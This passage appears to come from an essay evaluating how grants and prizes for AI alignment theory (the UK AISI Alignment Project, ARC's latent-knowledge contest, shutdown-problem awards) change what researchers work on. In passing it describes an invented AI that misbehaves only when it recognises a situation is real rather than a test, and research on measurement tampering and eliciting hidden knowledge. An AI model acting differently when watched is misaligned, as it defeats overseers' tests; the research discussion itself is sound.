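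The economists compared 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with nearly 400 scientists who had similar records and had won prestigious early-career awards. They gave more weight to the scientists who most resembled the investigators before the appointments, then compared how each group's output changed afterwards.

| Papers after appointment | Howard Hughes investigators, relative to the comparison group |
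|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 96% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own worst earlier work | 35% more |

The investigators also moved into newer topics. Azoulay and his colleagues took the extra flops as a sign that investigators were taking more risks, and that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had not just picked rising stars. That interpretation is reasonable, but flops rose only about as much as total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The more impressive result is that the share of papers in the top 1% rose by roughly 40%.

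The economists did not assign the appointments at random, and Howard Hughes may have spotted promise that publication records don't show. The blog Nintil calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true". It adds that Howard Hughes serves a narrow elite, and that Azoulay himself was unsure how far the model could grow. MaRS's *Shortage of game-changing innovators and projects, or wrong incentives?* points out that the comparison scientists also received smaller awards, which they had to top up with government grants. So the study can't separate the effect of longer funding from the effects of money, freedom and prestige.

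The study also examined a field quite different from alignment theory. A biology laboratory runs several projects at once and can carry on if one fails, whereas a theorist working alone may have only one. Citations are a poor measure in a small field, where a few dozen people who agree with each other can make a paper look important by citing it. The study still gives a funder good reason to test long grants that allow for failure, but not to expect twice as many breakthroughs.

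### How the Alignment Project chose its grantees

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and others joined later, and the total reached £27 million.

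Applicants first sent up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget, along with links to five earlier pieces of research. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If every applicant used the full word limit, reviewers had nearly a million words to read. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set the date for replies at a week after the deadline, although reviewers could start on early applications sooner.

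Each proposal had to pass five tests:

- It addressed a clearly stated problem within the programme's aims.
- It had definite objectives, methods and expected outcomes, and could realistically achieve them in the time and budget.
- It went beyond small improvements to existing work.
- It would produce tangible outputs, with a plan for getting people to use them.
- The team had the experience to deliver it, at a reasonable cost.

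The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and gave each applicant a research sponsor, one of its own experts, to help improve the plan over three or four weeks. These sponsors did not sit on the final panel, because they might have argued for projects they had helped to write. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding, about 7% of all applicants and 59% of those shortlisted. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

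After the first reviews, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that funding them would take another £13 million to £17 million. The new partners supplied £12 million.

Giving applicants a month with an expert seems a good use of time, especially for economists or mathematicians who have never worked on alignment. But the institute gave individual feedback only to people on the shortlist. The other 700 or so learned little about whether they had misunderstood the field or just written a weak proposal, which is a loss for a programme meant to attract newcomers. The institute could have ticked a reason on a standard list for each rejection, which would have taken little effort.

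The second test is awkward for hard problems. In 2021, Christiano could have explained clearly why eliciting latent knowledge mattered, but he could hardly have promised a method by a given month. An applicant can promise something smaller instead, such as a proof that one class of methods fails. That may be a useful discipline, but it also rewards people for choosing problems they already half know how to solve. The institute told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments, or between immediate and longer-term effects. But a proposal has to pass every test, so the importance of a problem can't make up for an uncertain plan.

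Small fields also produce conflicts of interest. UK AISI lists Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as an expert adviser to the project, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won one of the grants. The institute says it considered conflicts from the first stage onwards. That would be easier to believe if the institute published who had withdrawn from which decisions.

### The terms of the grants

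The Alignment Project is large but not very long-term. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for projects in general, and only 4 to 6 months for those the institute funds directly. At the longer end, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen announced a two-year grant that pays for five full-time researchers.

The institute pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. Grantees typically have a monthly call with their research sponsor. If they can't finish and have no good reason, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. A grant can pay a doctoral student for work on the project, but it isn't meant to cover a four-year doctorate, though a doctorate is one of the cheaper ways to fund several years of theory. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends.

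On these terms, the grants are more like the government grants in the Howard Hughes study than the Howard Hughes appointments, and most are shorter than either. A government has good reason to check how people spend public money, and a monthly call with someone who knows the field could save a newcomer from spending a long time on an unproductive approach. How much these checks push researchers towards safer problems depends on the milestones. A researcher who has to prove a theorem by September has a reason to choose one she can already see how to prove. If she has to describe the approaches she tried and why they failed, the funder gets just as much evidence of work without penalising an ambitious attempt.

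Fixed milestones have also become riskier because an AI system may quickly prove or undermine the results they specify. ARC spent about a person-year on a conjecture that an OpenAI model then undermined. If a theorist's grant lists five lemmas, an AI system may be able to prove all of them in an afternoon. Her time would then be better spent deciding which lemmas matter, so the grant should let her change the list.

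### Theoretical projects and first papers

The institute did not reserve a share of the money for theory, but several of the funded projects are largely mathematical. Its call listed research areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, as UK AISI explained at the launch.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one of the grants. They work on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that people who know more than the rule-maker still act as the rule-maker wants. They are interested in memory because designers can make an AI forget things in ways no employer could impose on a person.

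An invented example shows why this might help. An AI faces ten situations that look alike, of which nine are tests and one is real. Misbehaving gains it 5 points in the real case and loses it 1 point in each test. If it remembers enough to recognise the tests, it misbehaves only in the real case and gains 5 points. If its designers erase its memory after each situation and it can't tell them apart, misbehaving changes its score by an average of (5 − 9) ÷ 10 = −0.4 points each time, so it does better by behaving. This works only while the AI can't spot the tests, and the ELLIS group is studying how well models can spot them.

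Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. An ordinary optimiser behaves a little like a ball rolling downhill with friction. It settles in some valley, but it's hard to predict which one. Their method behaves more like a ball that never loses energy, and the chance of finding it in any region follows a known formula. They hope this will let designers steer training towards a complicated solution that is aligned instead of a simpler one that isn't. ARC has a similar difficulty with the two reporters, where ordinary training may produce the human simulator because it is simpler. Unlike ARC, Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test their idea on real models at a meaningful scale.

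In another Stanford project, Benjamin Van Roy aims to develop a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. John Duchi leads a related project on what data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Both projects could help define problems that contests such as AI Alignment Awards had to leave vague.

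The first papers came quickly. By September 2026 Bergemann and Morris had written *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* with Andrew Koh. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which credits the Alignment Project's support, appeared in July. It is about interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a much stronger system and detects wrong answers. The aim is for checking to take far less work than doing the task, without adding much to the work of the task itself.

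Matrix multiplication is a simple example of a problem whose answer takes less work to check than to find. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. To check the result, a person can pick a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiply it by both original tables in turn, multiply it by the claimed answer, and compare. That takes about three million operations, and a wrong answer passes at most half the time. Twenty checks take 60 million operations, and a wrong answer passes all of them less than once in a million times. An overseer with such a test would not need to understand how the AI found the answer. Such tests are much harder to design for work that depends on human judgement.

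*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an experimental paper that the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving funded, followed in September. The Australian AI Safety Institute, one of the project's partners, supported *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), another theory paper.

These papers show that the grantees are working, but they don't yet show that the grants paid for slow research, because a paper that appears within months of a grant probably builds on earlier ideas. *How to Avoid Debate* and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* also develop a line of research that Irving helped to start. As with Soares and the shutdown problem, a funder may recognise good work most easily when that work continues the funder's own. A handful of early papers can't show whether this affected the selection of the 60 projects as a whole.

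### Earlier grants for alignment theory

| Grant or scheme | Sum | Length | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's personal call | Not fixed | Not fixed | Must help alignment more than it helps AI in general |
| Open Philanthropy to MIRI, 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | None on topic |
| Open Philanthropy to ARC, November 2022 | $1.25 million | Two years | None on topic |
| OpenAI's Superalignment grants, 2023 | $100,000 to $2 million each, from $10 million | One year for student fellowships | Work on aligning superhuman AI |
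| Alignment Project, 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million each | 6 to 24 months recommended | Monthly reports against milestones |

Christiano offered topics that would be hard to turn into milestones. One was whether anyone with unlimited time and perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour could work out even roughly what that person wants. Another was making more precise arguments about which approaches won't work. He admitted he would favour topics he thought important. An individual spending his own money can do that without a panel or a monthly report, but applicants then depend heavily on one person's taste.

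Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave its larger theory grants as general support, so recipients could decide what to work on. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records one such grant to ARC, of $625,000 a year, which followed an earlier grant in March 2022. Over the next few years, ARC moved from eliciting latent knowledge to estimating averages. If the grant had been tied to milestones on the old problem, ARC would have had to ask permission to change direction or continue work it had begun to doubt.

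Coefficient Giving has also funded theory by university researchers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has a coauthor who was supported by the organization's grant to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on the limits of computation.

OpenAI launched its Superalignment grants with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. Universities, non-profits and individuals could apply for grants of up to $2 million, twice the Alignment Project's normal limit. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs, but a year is a short time for a student to learn a hard problem and make progress on it.

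The largest and most recent grant is for Resolution, a new non-profit, which announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for rigorous alignment research. Coefficient's chief executive called it the organisation's biggest grant for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires (2026). It is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed, and the rest depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

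Those conditions concern Resolution's capacity to do research rather than its findings, which suits theory better but could push the organisation to hire too fast. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution also says that it will either make progress or find evidence of why alignment is hard. If it finds only that evidence, its funder would still get part of what it paid for.

### When the funder leaves

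A long grant protects a researcher only until it ends. When the UK government announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it also promised a second round. In March, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still expected applications to reopen in the summer, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August, AISI had changed its notice to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

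The institute gave no reason in the notice. Several of the people who ran the programme had by then left to found Resolution. Resolution says it brings together researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Irving is Resolution's chief scientist. Given the timing, the departures are an obvious possible cause, but there may have been others. The departures may also have left some grantees without the research sponsor who understood their project.

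Someone who started a one-year project in early 2026 will therefore finish with no second round to apply to. A two-year grant lasts until early 2028. More than five months passed between the first application deadline and the public announcement of the awards. If the next funder is as slow, a six-month grantee would have to apply in the first month to avoid a gap in funding, and a two-year grantee by about the nineteenth month, with results already written up.

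OpenAI's programme had a similar problem. The company announced the Superalignment grants in December 2023 and disbanded its Superalignment team the following May, after the team's two leaders left. Existing grantees could finish their work, but they had lost the people most likely to argue for a second round of grants.

A funder can't promise that its staff will stay or its priorities won't change, but it can decide on renewal halfway through a grant and guarantee a final year at reduced pay if it doesn't renew. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute does something like this with its two-year phase-out. With a two-year grant, the decision would come after one year, which is early for theory, so the grant probably needs to last at least three or four years.

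### Telling slow progress from none

A theorist who has published nothing for two years may be close to an important idea or completely stuck, and may not know which. MIRI is one example. Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI's research and gave it only a modest one-year grant in 2016. A year later, Open Philanthropy offered it $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's paper on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In late 2020, MIRI announced that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

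That doesn't prove the grant was a mistake, since most ambitious research fails and MIRI did eventually say that its own had. But MIRI had kept much of the work private, so outsiders had little chance of noticing sooner. A funder who doesn't require milestones should ask for openness instead, unless publication would be dangerous.

A theorist can show progress before she has a finished result. She may be able to state the problem more exactly than a year ago, or show that a whole family of ideas fails for the same reason. Other people may have begun to use her definitions. Xu's rule for ARC depended partly on how long ARC went without tangible progress. The researcher and funder should agree at the start on how long such a period can last, before either has two years of work to defend.

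Outside reviewers could apply that rule every year or so. The experts in *TASTE* barely agreed on ordinary pairs of proposals, so one reviewer's opinion that a project is slightly disappointing should count for little. It makes more sense to stop a grant only when several reviewers independently conclude that nothing has changed.

### Money from AI companies

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contribute. The research could embarrass these companies, for example by showing that a method they rely on won't work on more capable models. OpenAI gives that possibility as a reason for its gift, arguing that if the leading methods fail to scale as expected, the world will need outsiders doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work".

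OpenAI also says its money will affect how many projects win but not which ones, according to Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. That is a good promise, but it covers only one company. The application guidance, which the institute wrote before OpenAI joined but when Anthropic was already a member, allows every funder in the coalition to review and score proposals by its own criteria. There is no public evidence that any company used this to block a project. The simplest safeguard would be to pool the companies' money and leave the scoring to people who don't work for them.

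Without a veto, a grant's criteria can also influence what applicants propose. The project asks applicants, in one of its five tests, to consider how their work fits the needs of industry or regulators. An applicant who wants to please may leave out any suggestion that a product shouldn't exist.

Charitable money also depends partly on the industry. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public, and puts the amount at stake at $40 billion a year. If share prices fall, money for theory could shrink too. Resolution is funded only by Coefficient Giving for now and hopes to add other funders once it has shown some success. A funder in that position can protect current grantees by paying several years of funding upfront, so that a bad year on the stock market affects only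 new grants.

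## Testing whether researchers changed what they work on

A funder that pays for work on hard problems because too few people choose them needs to know whether the money changed what anyone worked on. It can record what entrants and grantees worked on before and afterwards, but it also has to estimate what they would have worked on without the money. The usual way is to look at what similar people who didn't get the money worked on.

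A list of winners can't show whether a contest changed what researchers work on. Suppose eight of a contest's ten winners work on hard alignment problems two years later. If seven of those eight already did so before the contest, only one winner switched to these problems, and if she had already applied for jobs in the field, she might have switched anyway. Five of the hundred losing entrants may also have changed careers after spending a month on the problem, but the list would omit them.

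ChatGPT came out nine months after ARC's 2022 contest closed, and it drew many people into AI research whether or not they had ever entered a contest. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the contest's effect by including some of these people.

None of the alignment schemes appears to have published a comparison with similar people. The existing evidence is mostly testimony, career histories and citations. Testimony is probably the best of these because it at least covers what people would otherwise have done.

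### What people said after the AI Alignment Prize

When the 2017–2018 prize ended, one commenter observed that the winners all seemed either to work on alignment full time or to have enough financial support to concentrate on it. The commenter hadn't entered because they had a job and a winning entry would have taken them about a month.

Alexander Turner replied that when he won in the third round, he was researching computational molecule design and finishing his coursework. He had no research funding during the academic year, so he also worked as a teaching assistant. He had spent five to ten hours a week thinking about his idea, on and off over a few months, and also thought about it on walks, in the shower and in boring classes. A follow-up post took him about 13 hours, starting on a long flight.

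So a student with other commitments could win the prize. Its effect on what Turner worked on is less clear, since he had developed the idea for an application to CHAI and then extended it for a statistics project. He later wrote a doctoral thesis on how to stop AI systems from seeking power. The prize may have encouraged him to choose that topic, but CHAI may have too.

Garrabrant and Kosoy said more clearly that the prize had made a difference, but both were already working on alignment at MIRI. The prize affected which pieces of work they finished and published, but probably not which problems they chose. Helping researchers finish and publish can still be worth paying for, because they can't attract collaborators to an agenda they haven't written down. A funder should count this effect separately from getting researchers to change problems.

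Ryan Carey had published a paper on corrigibility, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, before the first round of the AI Alignment Prize opened, so the prize didn't redirect him to the subject. *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* lists a $2,500 award to him for work on corrigibility, and he was still working on it in 2023, when he commented on the AI Alignment Awards.

One commenter on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* had considered writing more to compete for the money, but in the end did no extra work. Another thought AI safety camps, where newcomers work on research projects in small teams, were "significantly more effective" than the prize, but gave no figures. Camp organizers do at least know who took part, which makes it easier to follow up with participants who didn't stand out.

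### Where ARC's 2022 winners went

| Winner | Around the time of the contest | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Marks | Doctoral student in pure mathematics | Interpretability research, then leading a safety team at Anthropic |
| Adam Jermyn | Astrophysicist | Independent AI safety researcher |
| Jacob Hilton | Researcher at OpenAI | Researcher on ARC's theory team |
| Beth Barnes | Alignment researcher at OpenAI | Testing models for dangerous abilities, first at ARC and then at METR |
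| Abram Demski | Alignment theorist at MIRI | Continued in alignment theory |

Marks is the best case for the contest having changed what a researcher works on. According to his Harvard page, *Samuel Marks*, he studied p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of number theory, and received his doctorate in May 2023, then became a postdoctoral researcher in interpretability. *Sam Marks*, a profile by MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, places him in its summer 2022 cohort. That was a few months after he won $20,000 from ARC. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which wants to oversee AI systems by checking the thinking behind their behaviour for anything suspicious, rather than by judging whether the behaviour looks good. MATS lists detecting when language models lie as one of the team's problems, and in October 2025 Marks published work on getting models to reveal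 secret knowledge. This is close to the problem ARC set.

The mathematician moved from a distant field to a hard alignment problem and stayed for years, as a funder would hope. But a mathematician who enters an alignment contest is already interested in alignment. The MATS cohort, which had 31 fellows and mentors from organisations including OpenAI, ARC and MIRI, could have brought him into the field without any prize. The contest may have made him more confident or helped him get a place in the cohort, which he could clarify in an interview.

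Jermyn made a similar move. According to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*, he worked on the evolution of stars as a research fellow from 2019 to 2022, then became an independent researcher on interpretability and AI safety. His fellowship was ending and Marks was close to finishing his doctorate, so both had to decide what to do next. A contest may influence people most at such moments, so a funder could advertise to people nearing the end of a fellowship or degree.

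Oam Patel's work before the contest is harder to establish. ML Anthology's *Patel, Oam* lists three papers, the earliest from 2023. In that paper, he and his co-authors changed a language model's internal activations while it was answering, to make its answers more truthful. The paper came after the contest and its subject is close to ELK, but this doesn't show what he would have studied without the contest.

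The prize didn't bring Hilton to alignment, because he was already in the field. According to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, he had worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback, interpretability, and how models improve with size. His doctorate was in set theory. While the contest was open, he published a post proposing work on truthful language models as preparation for aligning more powerful ones. He did move from experiments on language models to ARC's theoretical work, the kind of change these funders want.

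Hilton also fits the contest's aim of finding people for ARC to hire. A later notice, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, lists him as the only permanent member of the theory team besides Christiano and Xu. The contest let both sides try out the work before anyone changed jobs. But Hilton and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI, so ARC might have recruited him anyway.

Alignment Research Center's *Full-time researchers*, a staff list from late 2025, has five names, and only Hilton is also among the contest winners ARC named. If ARC gained one lasting theorist from the contest, it spent $274,000 in prize money to find him. That is a lot for recruitment alone, though ARC also wanted to teach people about the problem. Barnes joined ARC too, but she worked on testing models, which is useful but isn't the problem the contest was about.

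Most of the other winners whose earlier careers are easy to trace were already involved in AI alignment. Demski had shared a first prize in the AI Alignment Prize's last round, and John Maxwell had also won money in that contest. Krakovna and her two co-authors worked at DeepMind. Thane Ruthenis, whom the Alignment Research Center credited in 2022, also won money from the AI Alignment Awards the next year. Contests may have helped keep him working on hard problems, or he may simply like such problems and enter contests about them.

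The contest also affected people who won nothing. One entrant, who had moved to Berkeley shortly before it, later described weekend retreats about ELK and discussions of it over lunch and dinner. He guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. He also persuaded a friend from university to come and work on it with him. Within a year she was doing alignment research at Anthropic, on a different problem. He thought the contest had probably sped up her move considerably, though she already had a background in machine learning.

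This account is better evidence than a name on a winners' list because it describes how the change came about. The causes are still hard to separate, because the entrant credited ARC's report as well as the contest and pointed out that several efforts to build the alignment community had begun at about the same time. There were also few other concrete problems for a newcomer to try.

One of the four people ARC paid for earlier proposals had been on LessWrong for only about a month, and said the award made them want to try harder at ELK. But a survey of entrants would miss an engineer with about seven years' experience in machine learning who came up with two strategies in two hours and didn't send them in, for fear of wasting ARC's time.

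### Whether later research credits the contest

More research on ELK followed the contest, as would be expected if the contest drew people to the problem. But the papers mostly cite the report that Christiano, Cotra and Xu published before the contest opened.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, appeared ten months after the contest closed and cites the report. Burns and his colleagues looked for a sign of truth inside a language model without telling it which answers were true. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its internal state each time. They then trained a probe, a small added calculation that turns each internal state into a probability that the statement is true. The probe tries to keep this number low:

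*penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²*

The first part is large if the two probabilities don't add up to one. The second part prevents the probe from assigning 50% to every answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

This follows ARC's advice to look inside the model, but ARC's breaker could easily reply that a human observer's beliefs are consistent too, so the probe might find what a person would believe instead of what the model knows. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) generalizes this objection. It shows that many features besides knowledge pass the consistency test, and that such methods can pick up an opinion attributed to a character in the prompt. The paper cites ARC's report, and Vikrant Varma, one of the paper's co-authors, had shared an ELK prize with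 Krakovna. But he was at DeepMind before and after the prize, so his case mainly shows that he stayed interested in the problem.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Alex Mallen and colleagues, has a similar link. It cites the report and thanks Marks for feedback. Mallen's team trained models to give wrong answers in certain contexts and found that probes could often still recover the right ones. Nate Thomas, another ELK winner, co-wrote *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, a 2023 paper from Redwood Research. It turns the faked camera feed into test cases in which several measurements look good, either because the outcome is good or because someone has tampered with them. Thomas was already running Redwood when he entered the contest.

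Four years later, researchers still use ARC's ideas. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model to reveal what the first one knows, and cites ARC's report and the work by Burns and his colleagues. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats ELK as a basic obstacle to any argument that an AI is safe because it is honest. The system it proposes has to state its hidden assumptions in ordinary language so that people can inspect them, but the paper concedes that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

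*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes up a distinction drawn by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) between a direct translator and a human simulator. It trains a model on judgements from overseers of varying quality, tells the model how good the oversight is each time, and then asks it to act as if an ideal overseer were watching. Contest entrants had suggested something very similar, and ARC replied in 2022 that a model might learn only how real overseers behave and do something strange when asked about a level of oversight it had never seen. A researcher who read only the 2021 report would not have come across that reply. If the 2026 work had started from the contest's results, one would expect it to address the objection directly.

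Citations are therefore strong evidence that the report influenced research, but weak evidence that the contest did. They may understate the contest's influence, since someone can learn about a problem through a contest and later cite only the report. They may also overstate how much work the hard problem received. *MechELK* (2026), for example, tests its method on 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, and on 1,200 factual questions put to models trained to answer wrongly. The experimenters know the answers to all of these questions, whereas ARC's problem concerns questions whose answers nobody knows.

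That makes experiments possible, and they could well be a useful start. But a funder who counted every paper with "latent knowledge" in the title might conclude that it had moved researchers to a hard problem when they were working on an easier one with the same name. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) stays closer to the original problem. It proves that a training strategy can't solve ELK if it treats all agents that perform well across many situations equally. This fits ARC's conclusion that training has to favour the honest reporter in some other way.

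### The shutdown winners and the new grantees

Among the AI Alignment Awards winners, Elliott Thornley has the clearest record of follow-up work. He was a philosopher at Oxford and had worked on population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people. He wrote in his entry that he intended to keep investigating, and he later published *The Shutdown Problem*, a paper based on the same ideas, in the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

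He then worked with four co-authors on *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), which uses simple agents to test the training method from his entry. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can choose between a short run and a longer one. Each time an agent repeats a run length, it gets less reward for the coins. The agents learned to vary the length and still collected coins effectively within each run. This is only a toy experiment, but the proposal went from an essay to a working test in about a year.

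If the prize caused that work, the $16,000 was very well spent. But in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also paid Thornley to work on such questions through a fellowship for philosophers. The fellowship probably did more to free up his time, and the prize may have encouraged him to persist with this particular problem. Someone would have to ask him about the effect of each separately.

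The Alignment Project has attracted people from more distant fields, but its grants are too recent to test whether they keep working on alignment. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces a grant to two economists, Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University. Their project studies how to design interactions between people and AI systems that may not share their aims, a natural extension of economists' work on incentives.

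Much the same is true of Bergemann and Morris, who apply the economics of rule-making to alignment, and of Silverstein. She and a co-author had described an energy-conserving optimiser in 2022, before the grant, so the grant may have changed her question more than her method.

This could be relabelling or the start of successful recruitment, which would look similar at first because people bring the tools they have. The test is whether they then choose problems because they matter for alignment, or keep choosing problems that suit their tools. Bergemann's next three papers will be better evidence of that than the award.

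### What studies of other scientists found

Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) estimates how much extra money it takes to get scientists to change topics in biomedical research, a field with far more data than AI alignment. Myers studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health. Some calls set aside money for a particular topic, so scientists could apply for a grant on that topic or stay with their own subject. Myers compared the text of the calls with the scientists' earlier work to measure how far each would have to move from it.

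He found that getting scientists to change direction even slightly required a substantial amount of money. Scientists who switch have to read a new literature, find new collaborators and give up part of their advantage over others. He also found that targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which might more than offset the extra cost.

Biomedical scientists often have laboratories and equipment suited to one topic, so switching may be easier for a theorist. Still, a $5,000 prize seems unlikely to change an established researcher's direction much. It could pay for a few weeks of exploring a new topic, but continuing would require a job, a fellowship or a longer grant. Marks, Jermyn and Thornley all fit this pattern.

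A funder can also reduce how far researchers have to move from their own field. An economist asked to solve the alignment problem has to learn a new field, but she can start immediately if the question is how to write rules for an agent with a controllable memory. This approach probably gets more people for the money, but it favors the parts of alignment that resemble existing subjects, and the least familiar parts may stay neglected.

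*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi, 2021), a study of 405 prizes, is more encouraging. It matched each prizewinning topic with topics that had been growing similarly before the prize.

| In the years after the prize | Winning topics, relative to similar topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Researchers who stayed in the topic | 55% more |
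| Newcomers | 37% more |
| Leading scientists who joined | 47% more |

Extra research funding didn't explain the growth, which was stronger when the prize was specific to a discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money. Alignment prizes usually meet all three conditions. The figure for researchers who stayed is especially relevant to alignment because the field's critics worry that people abandon the hard problems.

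But scientists already respected these prizes, which were given for completed achievements. A whole discipline learned from the prize that a topic had produced something important. It wouldn't learn the same from a $10,000 award for an idea that ARC could still break. The committees may also have picked topics that were about to grow anyway.

### When the new work replaces better work

Moving researchers to a different problem doesn't always make their work more valuable. Suppose a prize moves four researchers to the funder's chosen problem for a year, two from pure mathematics and two from other alignment work. The funder values a year on its chosen problem at 1, a year on other alignment work at 0.8, and a year of pure mathematics at 0.1. The four years of work on the chosen problem then produce a net gain of 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2, or 2.2. If the other alignment work was actually worth 1.2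 a year, the net gain is only 1.4, and the funder would have done better to move only the two mathematicians.

These values depend on judgement, and contest organisers will tend to rate their own problem highly. Even so, the calculation shows why a researcher's previous work matters. If Hilton's work at OpenAI was equally valuable, his move added little to alignment overall, however useful it was to ARC. Marks left a subject that few people would expect to reduce the risks from AI, so his move was a gain if he was even moderately useful in his new field.

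A popular contest can also make people think alike. The entrant who described the retreats in Berkeley partly sympathized with the view that ELK reduced independent thinking about alignment. ARC had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. For two months, many junior researchers thought about ELK's diamond example in the same terms, when some of them might otherwise have noticed a different problem.

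In this case, the loss was probably small. The contest lasted about six weeks, most people spent tens of hours on it, and few newcomers set aside a better research plan to enter. The objection would be much stronger against a billion-dollar prize, or a three-year grant that requires a researcher to stay with one problem after better ones have appeared.

### An evaluation a funder could run

The cheapest improvement is to survey everyone who enters, including the losers. They are most of the people the scheme reached. The funder could ask:

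- What were you working on before you heard about the scheme, and for how many hours a week?
- What would you have done with the time you spent on your entry?
- What will you work on next if you win, and if you lose?

Entrants should answer when they submit, because they may remember their plans differently once they know the result. The judges must not see the answers, or entrants would feel pressure to credit the prize for their work, as Christiano described. A separate evaluator could hold the answers and promise that they won't affect any award.

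Even honest people are poor at predicting what they would have done without the grant, so the funder also needs a comparison group. The obvious choice is applicants who narrowly missed out, because they wanted the money, had similar records and wrote proposals of similar quality. The Howard Hughes study had to find comparable scientists elsewhere, but a grantmaker already has these applicants on file.

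The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, leaving 41 for comparison. Suppose that three years later 60% of the funded lead researchers are working on a hard alignment problem, compared with 40% of the others. That 20-point difference would be uncertain by about 20 points either way. Comparing only the 20 proposals on each side of the cut-off, where the applicants are most alike, would raise the uncertainty to about 30 points. An evaluator would need about 95 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference, so funders would have to combine several rounds or share their data.

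Funders could also get a cleaner comparison if reviewers funded the best proposals, rejected the weak ones and drew lots among the rest. Little would be lost, because the experts in *TASTE* barely agreed on which of two ordinary proposals was better. Irving had about 100 very promising applications before he had the money to fund them all. If a funder in that position could pay for only half of them, choosing by lottery instead of another round of scoring would help it test whether the grants changed what researchers worked on.

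For a prize, the evaluator could compare people who just won with people who just missed. ARC's 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions would suit this, since a fairly clear rule divided them. But the comparison would measure only the effect of winning, not of entering. If a month of thinking about ELK changed winners and losers equally, the two groups would look the same and the contest would seem to have had no effect.

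To measure the effect of the contest itself, an organiser could invite a random half of a group of 2,000 doctoral students in mathematics and physics. If 20 of the invited students and five of the others enter, the invitations brought in about 15 people. That is too few to reveal a difference in careers between the two groups, but the organiser would know whether the contest had reached anyone new and could ask those people what happened next.

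Each follow-up should last at least three years. A year after ARC's contest, Marks was still finishing a doctorate in number theory, and a quick check might have recorded him only as a mathematician who had won a prize. An evaluator could review everyone's papers, posts and jobs once a year, including those of people who stop answering emails. Two readers who don't know who won should decide whether each person is working on a hard problem, using a definition written before the results. They should record separately any work that uses the problem's name but tests something easier.

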